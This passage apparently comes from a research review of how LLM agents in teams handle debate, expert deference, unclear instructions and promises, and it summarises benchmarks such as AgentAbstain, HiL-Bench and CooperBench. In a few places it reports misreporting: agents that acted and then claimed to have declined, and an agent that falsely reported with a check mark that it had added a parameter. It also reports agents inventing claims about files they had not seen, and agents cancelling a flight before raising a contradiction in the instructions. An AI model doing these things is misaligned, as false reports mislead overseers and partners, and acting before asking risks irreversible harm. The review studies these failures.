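The researchers chose evidence that always contained what the receiver needed, and every task had an answer they could check. In a deployed system, the receiver's own evidence may be poor, which would make relying on another agent more sensible.

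### Debates that lower accuracy

An agent in a debate must weigh several answers at once. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates with teams of three agents on common-sense questions, general knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school word problems. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. They used 100 questions per task and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows five of their ten teams.

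| Team | Common sense, before → after | General knowledge, before → after | Word problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
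| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on common-sense questions and for seven on general knowledge, but raised it for six on word problems. Several of the changes were smaller than the standard errors, including those for the team of three GPT-4o-mini agents. The large losses all involved the two weaker models. On the general-knowledge questions, which had four options, the team of three Mistral agents scored about as well after debate as it would have by guessing.

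Wynn and colleagues attribute part of the harm from debate to weak agents misleading strong ones. The results support this only in part, because teams of identical agents also lost accuracy. Much of the accuracy lost by adding weak agents is also lost before the debate. On general knowledge, a single GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, while a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents scored 65.8% by voting before debate and 58.8% after it.

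The agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. That alone doesn't prove that they listened badly, because an agent that starts with mostly right answers has more of them to lose. For example, an agent with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones that changed 10% of the right ones to wrong and corrected 30% of the wrong ones would lose eight and gain six, even though it corrected errors at three times the rate at which it made them. The drop in team accuracy is better evidence of harm.

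The instructions to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer may have encouraged agents to switch answers. The baseline vote also used first attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of being asked to revise. The second-attempt test by Gong and colleagues suggests that revision alone does little damage, though it used other models and tasks.

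In these debates, agents defer too much, while in the failed debates described earlier, they ignore many corrections. Both can happen in one conversation if two agents ignore a third agent's correction and keep their wrong answer, and the third then defers to them.

### Teams that know who the expert is

An agent could avoid both errors if it knew whose message to trust. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four agents that talked for four rounds. In two of the tasks, borrowed from research on human groups, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. One agent received the official reasoning about each item, and the researchers told some teams which agent that was.

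On the moon task, the teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's own when nobody named the expert, and 82% more when somebody did. On the sea task, the figures were 56% and 59%. Given the standard errors, naming the expert had no detectable effect on either task. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both now old.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring to it. In one, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused, because the team would be on the sunlit side of the moon and spacesuits regulate temperature. Another non-expert said that both sides had valid points and proposed eighth place. That agent gave the expert's message some weight, but far less than it deserved, since only the expert had the official information. On the moon task, teams that compromised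 more did worse and teams that yielded to the expert more did better (r = 0.55 and r = −0.44 with the size of the gap). The sea task showed no significant relationship. These are correlations, so teams might also have compromised more on rankings they found harder.

The second part of the study used question sets in which different models answered different questions correctly. For each question, the researchers identified the agent with the most expertise by checking which agents had answered correctly, then told the team which agent it was.

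| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

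Teams that were not told who their expert was lost 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, relative to the last column. Teams that were told lost 24%. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that teams lose up to 41.1% of their expert's performance even when told who the expert is. On four of the five sets, the teams that were told did better than the best single model, though with only 100 questions per set, some of these differences are too small to mean much.

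Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fail more because they don't use a known expert than because they can't identify one. The survival tasks support this, but the results suggest the opposite on the question sets, where naming the expert closed between 41% and 80% of the gap to the last column on every set except MMLU-Pro. One possible reason is that agents can compromise between two rankings but not between two answers to a factual question. Real systems have no answer key for picking the expert, so the results with a named expert are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of how such systems would perform.

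### Reported errors counted as adopted errors

All these measurements depend on recognising when an agent has adopted a claim. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that showing every agent its teammates' full output raised the team's rate of false statements from 0.492 to 0.658, and interpreted this as errors spreading between agents. He has since withdrawn that interpretation, and the new version of the paper, Rodrigues (2026), *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, explains how the scoring could produce such an increase even if no teammate believed the error.

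The experiment had three agents plan a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, and an LLM judge flagged any statement that contradicted the facts. Suppose the planner wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. The planner has reported the error, as it should, but the judge counts the sentence as a false statement because it contains the wrong city.

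Only the judge's summaries had been saved from the June runs, so Rodrigues could not rescore them. He used the outputs of a later, unpublished version of the experiment, which had shown a similar increase. Three models from different companies labelled each fact in each output as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, stated correctly or absent. The total rate of wrong values mentioned is the sum of the rates for the first two labels. The table gives the results for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as average shares of the six facts checked in each output.

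| | No messages exchanged | Full output shared | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Wrong value only attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| Either of these | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| Original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |

Sharing output made agents mention wrong values far more often, but not assert them more often. Of the 50 outputs that the planner and the third agent, an advisor, wrote after seeing the booking agent's work, 49 attributed the wrong city to someone else and none adopted it. The booking agent asserted the wrong city in 96% of its outputs without messages and in 80% with them, and reported the conflict in the remaining 20%. The drop may be due to chance, but the original judge could not have detected it because it scored both kinds of output as false.

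The new result is also tentative, because people have not yet checked the labels, only ten trials used full sharing, and the instructions told agents to flag discrepancies, which encouraged them to report errors. With agents running on Llama, 2 of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong city. In later trials with two Claude judges, sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree and raised it by 1.6 points if one was enough. The study therefore doesn't rule out that errors spread, but it does show that a judge must distinguish making a claim from reporting someone else's, especially in comparisons where one group of agents sees more of its teammates' mistakes. Experiments that score only final answers are much less prone to this problem.

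### Conditions that change uptake

An agent depends less on a message when it has evidence of its own, as it should. On the reading-comprehension tasks, Gong and colleagues found that showing GPT-4o-mini the draft raised its accuracy from 14% to 86% when it did not have the passage, and from 64% to 87% when it did. An agent without other evidence evidently does use what another tells it.

Wynn and colleagues found that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely to do so as more agents agreed, though the size of the effect varied a good deal between models and tasks. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight in the survival tasks and found that the larger the team, the further its ranking fell behind the expert's. Simple averaging would produce the same pattern, since the expert's share of the average falls from a half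 to an eighth. Averaging also offers some protection against sabotage. When one agent was told to sabotage the ranking, the team's result barely suffered.

When Gong and colleagues presented the HotpotQA draft as the output of an unverified tool, or removed its source, they found no detectable difference in how often receivers lost right answers. Receivers were therefore probably not copying the draft out of deference to a teammate. Committing to an answer before seeing the draft also made little difference, and receivers that did so still gave up right answers for wrong ones.

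Instructions did not reliably help. An explicit instruction to put the evidence first did not change the number of lost answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses for some models and increased them for others, with no significant effect on HotpotQA. Two people read 60 reasoning texts from cases where the receiver had adopted the draft's wrong answer, and they agreed almost every time that the receiver had cited the relevant evidence first. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, and in many cases the agents then abandoned right answers more often.

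In another test by Gong and colleagues, receivers improved most when the researchers told them where the draft's error was. A general warning helped less, and it didn't help when the researchers pointed to the wrong place. But the researchers could locate the error only because they already knew the right answer.

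## Experiments with unclear instructions

When an instruction leaves something out, agents often guess, and many of the questions they do ask don't address what is missing. Most of the evidence comes from single agents that can question a simulated user. Only a few small experiments have one agent question another, and none seems to give a subagent an unclear instruction from an orchestrator and let it ask for clarification.

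### When a question is worth asking

To ask well, an agent has to do five things:

1. Notice that something is missing or unclear.
2. Judge that the gap matters for the task.
3. Work out who can fill it.
4. Put a question precise enough to bring out the missing fact.
5. Use the reply.

In the Spotify run described earlier, the Supervisor should have noticed that it had no access token and asked the Spotify agent how to get one.

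Asking also has a cost, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. A question is worth asking when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent has misread the instruction, L is the effort of redoing the work, and c is the effort of asking. Suppose L is 10 and c is 2. If p is 30%, guessing wastes an expected 3 units of effort, so the agent should ask. If p is 10%, the expected waste is 1, and it should proceed. The break-even point is 20%.

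This assumes that the reply resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability a, and the agent otherwise acts on its guess, the benefit of asking falls to a × p × L. In the 30% case, asking is then worthwhile only if a is above two thirds. An agent that asks vague questions, or asks someone who doesn't know the answer, may therefore do better to guess.

Whether an agent should ask depends as much on how harmful a mistake would be as on how likely it is. If a mistake can't be undone and its harm is rated at 100, a 3% chance of misreading the instruction is enough to justify a question. The burden of a question also varies. An orchestrator can probably answer with less effort than a busy person, and if the burden is 0.2 for a question and 10 for redoing the work, the break-even chance of misreading falls to 2%. Subagents should then ask their orchestrators much more readily than they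 would ask a user.

*LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with information removed, states the same rule in words. It measures how much each question improves performance but does not assign a value to c, the burden of the interruption on the user. Without that value, a benchmark can show that an agent asked too few questions to finish its tasks, but not that it asked the right number.

### Complete and incomplete versions of the same task

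Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents can tell a complete task from an incomplete one. They used a largely automatic process to generate 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. Each pair contains two versions of a task that differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one version and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always asks fails every pair.

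Two of the eight categories concern unclear instructions. In one, the instruction lacks a detail the action needs, and in the other, the requested action is ambiguous. The table shows five of the 17 models. "Held back" is the share of incomplete versions that the agent handled correctly, counting only pairs whose complete version it got right.

| Model | Missing detail: both versions right | Missing detail: held back | Ambiguous action: both versions right | Ambiguous action: held back |
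|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 76.1% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 71.2% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 60.3% | 53.3% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 36.9% | 28.1% | 32.1% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair is worth about 3 points and small differences between models mean little. But the two leading models score much lower on ambiguous actions than on missing details. One likely reason is that a missing detail leaves a visible blank in a tool call, while an ambiguous request lets the agent fill every field using the first interpretation that occurs to it.

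Across all eight categories, agents went ahead without comment in 19.7% of the incomplete tasks. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but didn't clearly refuse or ask either. If a subagent responded this way, its orchestrator would not learn what was missing. In 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed that it had declined.

Agents handled 80.6% of the complete versions correctly on average, so fewer than a fifth ended in a needless question or refusal. Some of the failures had other causes. Gemini 3 Flash got 91.7% of the complete versions right but only 43.6% of the incomplete ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the incomplete versions (79.0%) than on the complete ones (76.5%).

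Liu and colleagues also found that agents don't adjust to the stakes. The judge classified 63.0% of responses as refusals when the task would change something, such as sending an e-mail, and 62.0% when it only called for a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, though asking first would have taken only one message. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found something similar with unclear instructions for running computer systems. When the target was ambiguous, agents often acted on the wrong one, and hints about how much of the system an action could affect made little difference.

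In AgentAbstain, a run ends when the agent asks a question, without anyone answering it. Refusing the task scores as well as asking. The results therefore measure how well agents recognise that they shouldn't proceed, but not how good their questions are or how much an answer would have helped.

### Programming tasks with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user to answer agents' questions. GPT-4o shortened 500 real bug reports that people had judged detailed enough to act on, removing much of the detail. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full report and otherwise replying that it didn't have the information.

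In one experiment, the agents received either version and could ask questions if they chose to. Three prompts encouraged questions to different degrees. The first number in each cell is the share of needed questions that the agent failed to ask, and the second is the share of complete reports on which it asked anyway.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
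| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Encouraging models to ask questions mostly changed how often they asked, and did much less to improve their ability to tell when a question was needed. Under moderate encouragement, Llama asked questions on 91% of the incomplete reports and 95% of the complete ones. DeepSeek asked less the more the prompt encouraged it. Only Claude Sonnet 4 under strong encouragement missed few needed questions and asked few needless ones. The researchers looked only at the first three turns, so they counted an agent that asked later as having missed the question. All six models are now old.

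In a second experiment, the agents had to ask questions. Every model fixed more bugs than it had with the short report and no answers, but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, the two Claude 3.5 models up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. The paper at one point wrongly describes the 80% as the share of lost performance that the agents recovered. For example, an agent that reached 50% of its full-report score without questions and 80% with them would have recovered 60% of the loss.

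The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about four questions that the code couldn't answer. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions and learned about as much. DeepSeek asked about details of the program that a user was unlikely to know, and Llama's questions were too general, such as whether any workarounds existed. Qwen also ignored input that it had asked for. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway, and it fixed slightly fewer bugs in those runs (52%) than in runs where it hadn't learned the locations (55%).

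Some gaps in instructions become apparent only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) puts three to five such gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define quick. The agent can ask questions through a tool that supposedly reaches a person but actually calls Llama-3.3-70B. The model compares each question with a list of the gaps and returns the stored answer if the question matches one, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

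| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
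| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The benchmark's design magnifies the fall from 90.7% to 39.3%, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it resolves each of four gaps with probability 0.61, it gets all four in 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a fairer measure of how well an agent asks. The benchmark also includes only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing (5% at most), so it leaves out the many gaps in ordinary work that a sensible guess would fill.

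Trinh and colleagues tested whether the gaps emerge during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. A subagent that can ask questions only before it starts would therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

### Which gaps prompt a question

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of unclear instructions on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four kinds of scaffolding, for a total of 20,160 runs.

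Nobody answered the agents' questions in these experiments either. The researchers estimated how much answers would have improved results by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the task with complete instructions. This is optimistic because it assumes that one answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent makes full use of it. The third column below gives a rough minimum for how often agents asked, calculated from the published gains.

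| Version of the task | Success | Runs with a question, at least | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 9% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 32% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 9% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 13% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 33.7% | 4% | 36.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 0.0% | 4% | 3.2% |

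Agents asked most often when they had no goal, a problem that is hard to overlook. They asked much less often when the goal was ambiguous. This difference agrees with the AgentAbstain results.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the agents should have asked. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing restrictions, but every finished run broke a rule that the instruction no longer mentioned. An agent can't ask about every prohibition that its user might have in mind, so the result is a good reason to state restrictions in the instruction. Ambiguous restrictions are a better test, because the agents had some sign that a rule existed and still rarely asked.

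### Needless questions and questions that miss

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models. It gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 74 tasks to carry out in a web browser. GPT-5.6-terra played the users. It rewrote each task in the words of a particular kind of person, such as a retiree, often leaving out requirements, and answered up to five questions per run.

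On average, agents met 68.9% of the requirements when they received the original task and 44.1% when they received a user's version of it. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out.

Li and colleagues then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. On the users' versions, the share of requirements met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so the extra questions didn't help. On the original versions of the 36 tasks that involved an action, the number of tasks whose requirements were met fell from 21 (58.3%) to 17 (47.2%). Those instructions were already complete, and the simulated user answered with conditions that weren't in them. A needless question can therefore lead to a mistake as well as waste time.

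Better questions would have recovered only part of the loss. Of the runs that scored below the original version, 17.1% lost points only on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said and still got something wrong.

Low hit rates reduce the value of asking under the decision rule. On the programming tasks in HiL-Bench, about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions missed every gap. Suppose a question has a 26% chance of hitting the gap, a redo takes 10 units of effort and a question takes 2. Even an agent that is certain to be wrong without asking then saves an average of only 2.6 units for the 2 it spends on the question. Trinh and colleagues discourage asking too many questions by scoring agents on the harmonic mean of the share of gaps resolved and the share of questions that hit one. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps with 50 questions,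 only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes such misses to a preference for generic, safe questions in models whose training doesn't reward them for reducing uncertainty. This explanation fits Llama's question about workarounds, but it fits DeepSeek less well because DeepSeek's questions were too specific for the user to answer.

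All these results depend on the simulated user. *PersonaCUABench* cites an experiment that replaced another benchmark's simulated customers with 451 people. In that experiment, the simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and their first messages were more complete. *ClarEval* (2026) avoids invented answers by using a fixed script with rules for each reply, which makes models easier to compare but the conversation less natural.

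A simulated user is less of a drawback for studying systems of several agents. GPT-4o with a full bug report resembles an orchestrator, since both are language models that hold information another agent needs. But the simulated user has no other task and always has the complete specification, while an orchestrator is in the middle of its own task and may have only the user's vague request.

### Agents that question other agents

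The most direct evidence comes from a puzzle experiment in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. Two agents had to put objects into the right bins, and each knew half of the rules. In one version, the agents could volunteer rules but not ask for them. In another, they could ask for rules but share one only when asked. A third version allowed both.

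| Model, reasoning step by step | Volunteering only | Asking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 52.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0% | 39.3% | 44.7% |

Asking for rules worked better than volunteering them for all three models. An agent that asks needs to know only what it lacks itself, and doesn't have to guess which rules would be useful to its partner. With Llama-3.1-8B, 79% of the volunteered rules were redundant, compared with fewer than 1% of those shared in reply to a question. However, about 13% of the questions concerned objects whose place the asker already knew, and partners left about 10% of the questions unanswered.

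These agents had learned to play from examples written by a planning program, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents ask each other questions without such training. It also tested missing facts rather than unclear instructions. Success is a poor measure of communication in this game, because Llama-3.1-8B agents that didn't reason step by step and couldn't communicate still solved 84.7% of the puzzles, largely by trying placements until they worked.

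In other experiments, the rules or the prompt require agents to ask questions. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), an agent has to request a missing piece of data from the agent that holds it. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) instructs an agent to identify what is missing and ask its peers targeted questions. These designs can show what agents do once they know they should ask, but an agent with an unclear instruction may not know that. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a separate questioner between agents as a fix, which does not test whether the agents themselves ask.

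Delegation can also hide uncertainty about what the user meant. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a user asked when Abby Jimenez's 2026 book *The Night We Met* came out. GPT-5, as orchestrator, told another agent to find the release date of Lord Huron's song with the same title. The agent correctly answered 2015, so the user got the wrong answer. That agent had no reason to ask for clarification because its instruction was clear. Only the orchestrator could have noticed the uncertainty, but it had replaced the user's question with its own guess. Orchestrators in this study added more to the queries they delegated than single agents added to their own searches.

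An annotator counting unasked clarifications would probably miss this case if they looked only at the agent that did the search. A subagent's willingness to ask also helps little when the orchestrator misreads a request and then writes confident instructions based on that misreading.

### Why agents don't ask

One proposed reason agents guess instead of asking is that their training rewards finished tasks and never penalises guesses. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward that added 0.3 for each question about missing information and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. The model received a further reward at the end for the share of missing information it had identified. Counting the question rewards alone, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of identifying missing information. The trained model resolved more gaps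 in its instructions, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions.

These experiments show that models can learn to ask clarifying questions, but not that ordinary training taught them not to, although other results make that plausible. Qwen 3 Coder was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4 but never chose to ask, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain why it didn't. On AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models held back more accurately than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at holding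 back. A direct test would train two copies of one model that differ only in whether training penalizes a wrong guess more than a question.

Agents may also fail to ask for clarification because the system gives them no turn for questions. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent can only delegate a subtask or submit the final answer, and neither action is meant for answering a subagent. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), subagents can't see the orchestrator's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files it gives them. *MS-Eval* (2026) tells the orchestrator to make every instruction self-contained, and to resume an existing subagent when it already has the relevant context. A subagent in such a system could still return a question instead of a result, but the orchestrator would have to recognise it as a question and delegate again.

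The puzzle experiment comes closest to testing this cause between agents. When agents that could only volunteer information were also allowed to ask for it, their success rate rose by 22 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 4 for Llama-3-8B. Scaffolding also affected how often agents asked questions in AM-Bench. With the NullClaw scaffold, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three scaffolds. This spread was wider than the one Huang and colleagues found between models. But permission to ask is not enough by itself, since Qwen 3 Coder was allowed to ask and never did.

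The agent that receives the question may not know the answer either. In a conversation from *AsymPuzl* (2025), two GPT-4o agents had different views of a puzzle. One assumed that its partner could see both views and asked it to confirm a match. The partner could see only its own view but replied anyway, with the wrong order, and the pair lost several turns. Yan reported the same behaviour from Cognition's larger model, which made up theories about files it hadn't seen.

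If agents often get answers like these, it would be reasonable for them to ask less, but nobody seems to have tested whether they learn to. A researcher could keep the question the same and vary only what the answering agent knows and whether it may say that it doesn't know. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE had explicit instructions to admit when it lacked the information, which orchestrators often don't have.

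## Experiments comparing what agents say with what they do

An agent can get the right answer from its partner and still do something else. MAST classifies this as a reasoning-action mismatch, but the label covers three different gaps, and a partner can detect only one of them. Tests of single agents show that models often choose wrongly even when they have what they need to choose correctly. Tests of pairs show agents breaking explicit promises, although one paper's estimates of the share of failures involving this range from 3.7% to 32%.

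### Three gaps under one label

| Gap between | Example | What an observer has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning and action | An agent reasons that it must back up a file before deleting it, then deletes it without a backup | The reasoning and the action |
| Private reasoning and message | An agent works out a correction, then sends its partner a message without it | The reasoning and the message |
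| Promise and action | An agent tells its partner that it will add a setting, then doesn't add it | The message and the finished work |

An agent normally sees its partner's messages but not its partner's private reasoning. It may notice a bad action or an unhelpful message, but it can't tell that its partner had reasoned correctly beforehand. A broken promise is easier to detect because the agent already has the promise and only needs to compare it with the result, though it can't do this if the agents can't see each other's work. A person reading the trace can find all three gaps if the system recorded the reasoning.

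### Two programmers, one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of promises between agents. The researchers gave each agent in a pair a different feature to add to the same open-source program. The features were compatible but usually touched the same code. The researchers' own solutions, written separately for each feature, conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

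The researchers began with real changes to 12 popular libraries and wrote further features that someone might plausibly add at the same time. They also wrote tests for each feature and, for each group of features, a joint solution to show that all of them could work together. Every pair of features in a group became a task, so a group of six yielded 15 tasks. The 199 features yielded 652 tasks, but the sample is less varied than its size suggests because two libraries, Jinja and Click, account for 38% of the tasks.

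Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code. It could take up to 100 actions and send messages at any time, which the other agent received at the start of its next step. Afterwards, software merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. If the changes conflicted, the software tried keeping both sides, then used a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. In the comparison condition, one agent added both features alone.

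| Model | One agent, both features | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Across all five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, or 46% fewer. The loss is 30% in the paper's abstract and 41% in its estimate adjusted for task difficulty.

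Khatua and colleagues report two results in the COLM conference version of their paper that make the need to merge work a less convincing explanation for why pairs of agents do worse than single agents. Pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about 3 out of 10. On tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time.

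In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would be unavoidable if each added agent brought another feature that had to pass its tests. If each feature passed independently with probability 0.83, all of them would pass 69% of the time with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured scores for three and four agents are lower, so larger teams probably had additional trouble coordinating.

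### What the messages achieved

Letting agents exchange messages made no significant difference to their success, although they spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messages did help with conflicting edits, but software could also resolve these. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed the tests on 20.4% of tasks when they could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't. When the software also tried keeping both sides of a conflict, they passed on 26.6% with messages and 26.7% without.

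One pair, for example, worked on Jinja, which fills in text templates. Each agent had to add a parameter to the same function, which groups items. The first agent's parameter, `case_sensitive`, should have been off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a collision, the second agent added both parameters, and it reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent had earlier given the correct default and could have caught the error from this message alone, but it didn't object.

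Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing where to edit but neglect what the code should do. The researchers' prompt may have contributed to this. In it, they told agents to coordinate by specifying exact file paths and line numbers and emphasised preventing merge conflicts, but did not ask them to agree on default values or behaviour.

An LLM judge also searched the conversations for poor messages. Depending on the model, it marked needless repetition in 0% to 37.1% of conversations, unanswered or evaded questions in 0% to 21.3%, and false claims in 0% to 6.9%. The judge could assign only one label per conversation and had to support it with at least two exact quotations, so these rates are probably too low.

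### Broken promises and wrong expectations

For 50 failed runs, the researchers read the conversations and the merged code themselves and assigned each run one underlying cause.

| Cause | Share of 50 runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation | 42% | One agent clearly said what it was doing, and its partner acted as if that work didn't exist |
| Broken commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or didn't keep to an agreement its partner could check |
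| Poor communication | 26% | Agents didn't effectively convey intentions, questions or progress |

Under the definitions used here, most of the wrong expectations count as ignored input. For example, an agent working on the text-generation library Outlines warned its partner that adding the first agent's code to the partner's own copy would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a report from the university institute that partly funded the study, presents this exchange as typical of what surprised the researchers. But the partner did what it had said it would do, and the failure lay in its response to the warning.

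In one true broken promise, an agent said it would add two parameters, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to a piece of code. It later reported, with a check mark, that it had added both, but the merged code contained only the first, and the tests failed. Its partner couldn't check the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

In a separate analysis of all the failed runs, GPT-5 assigned each run a main symptom. Overlapping work was the most common (33.2%), followed by incompatible designs (29.7%). Broken commitments made up only 3.7%, and claims that the partner couldn't verify made up 4.3%. Human labels matched GPT-5's in 48 of 50 runs.

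The rates for the symptom (3.7%) and the cause (32%) may differ for several reasons. The symptom covers only confident reports of changes that turn out to be missing, while the cause also covers agreements that an agent never made checkable. A broken promise can also show up as overlapping work, which the judge would then record as the main symptom. Chance may also contribute, since the 32% represents 16 of 50 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 46%. The 32% figure better indicates how often broken commitments contribute to failure, but it depends on the researchers' interpretation of each run.

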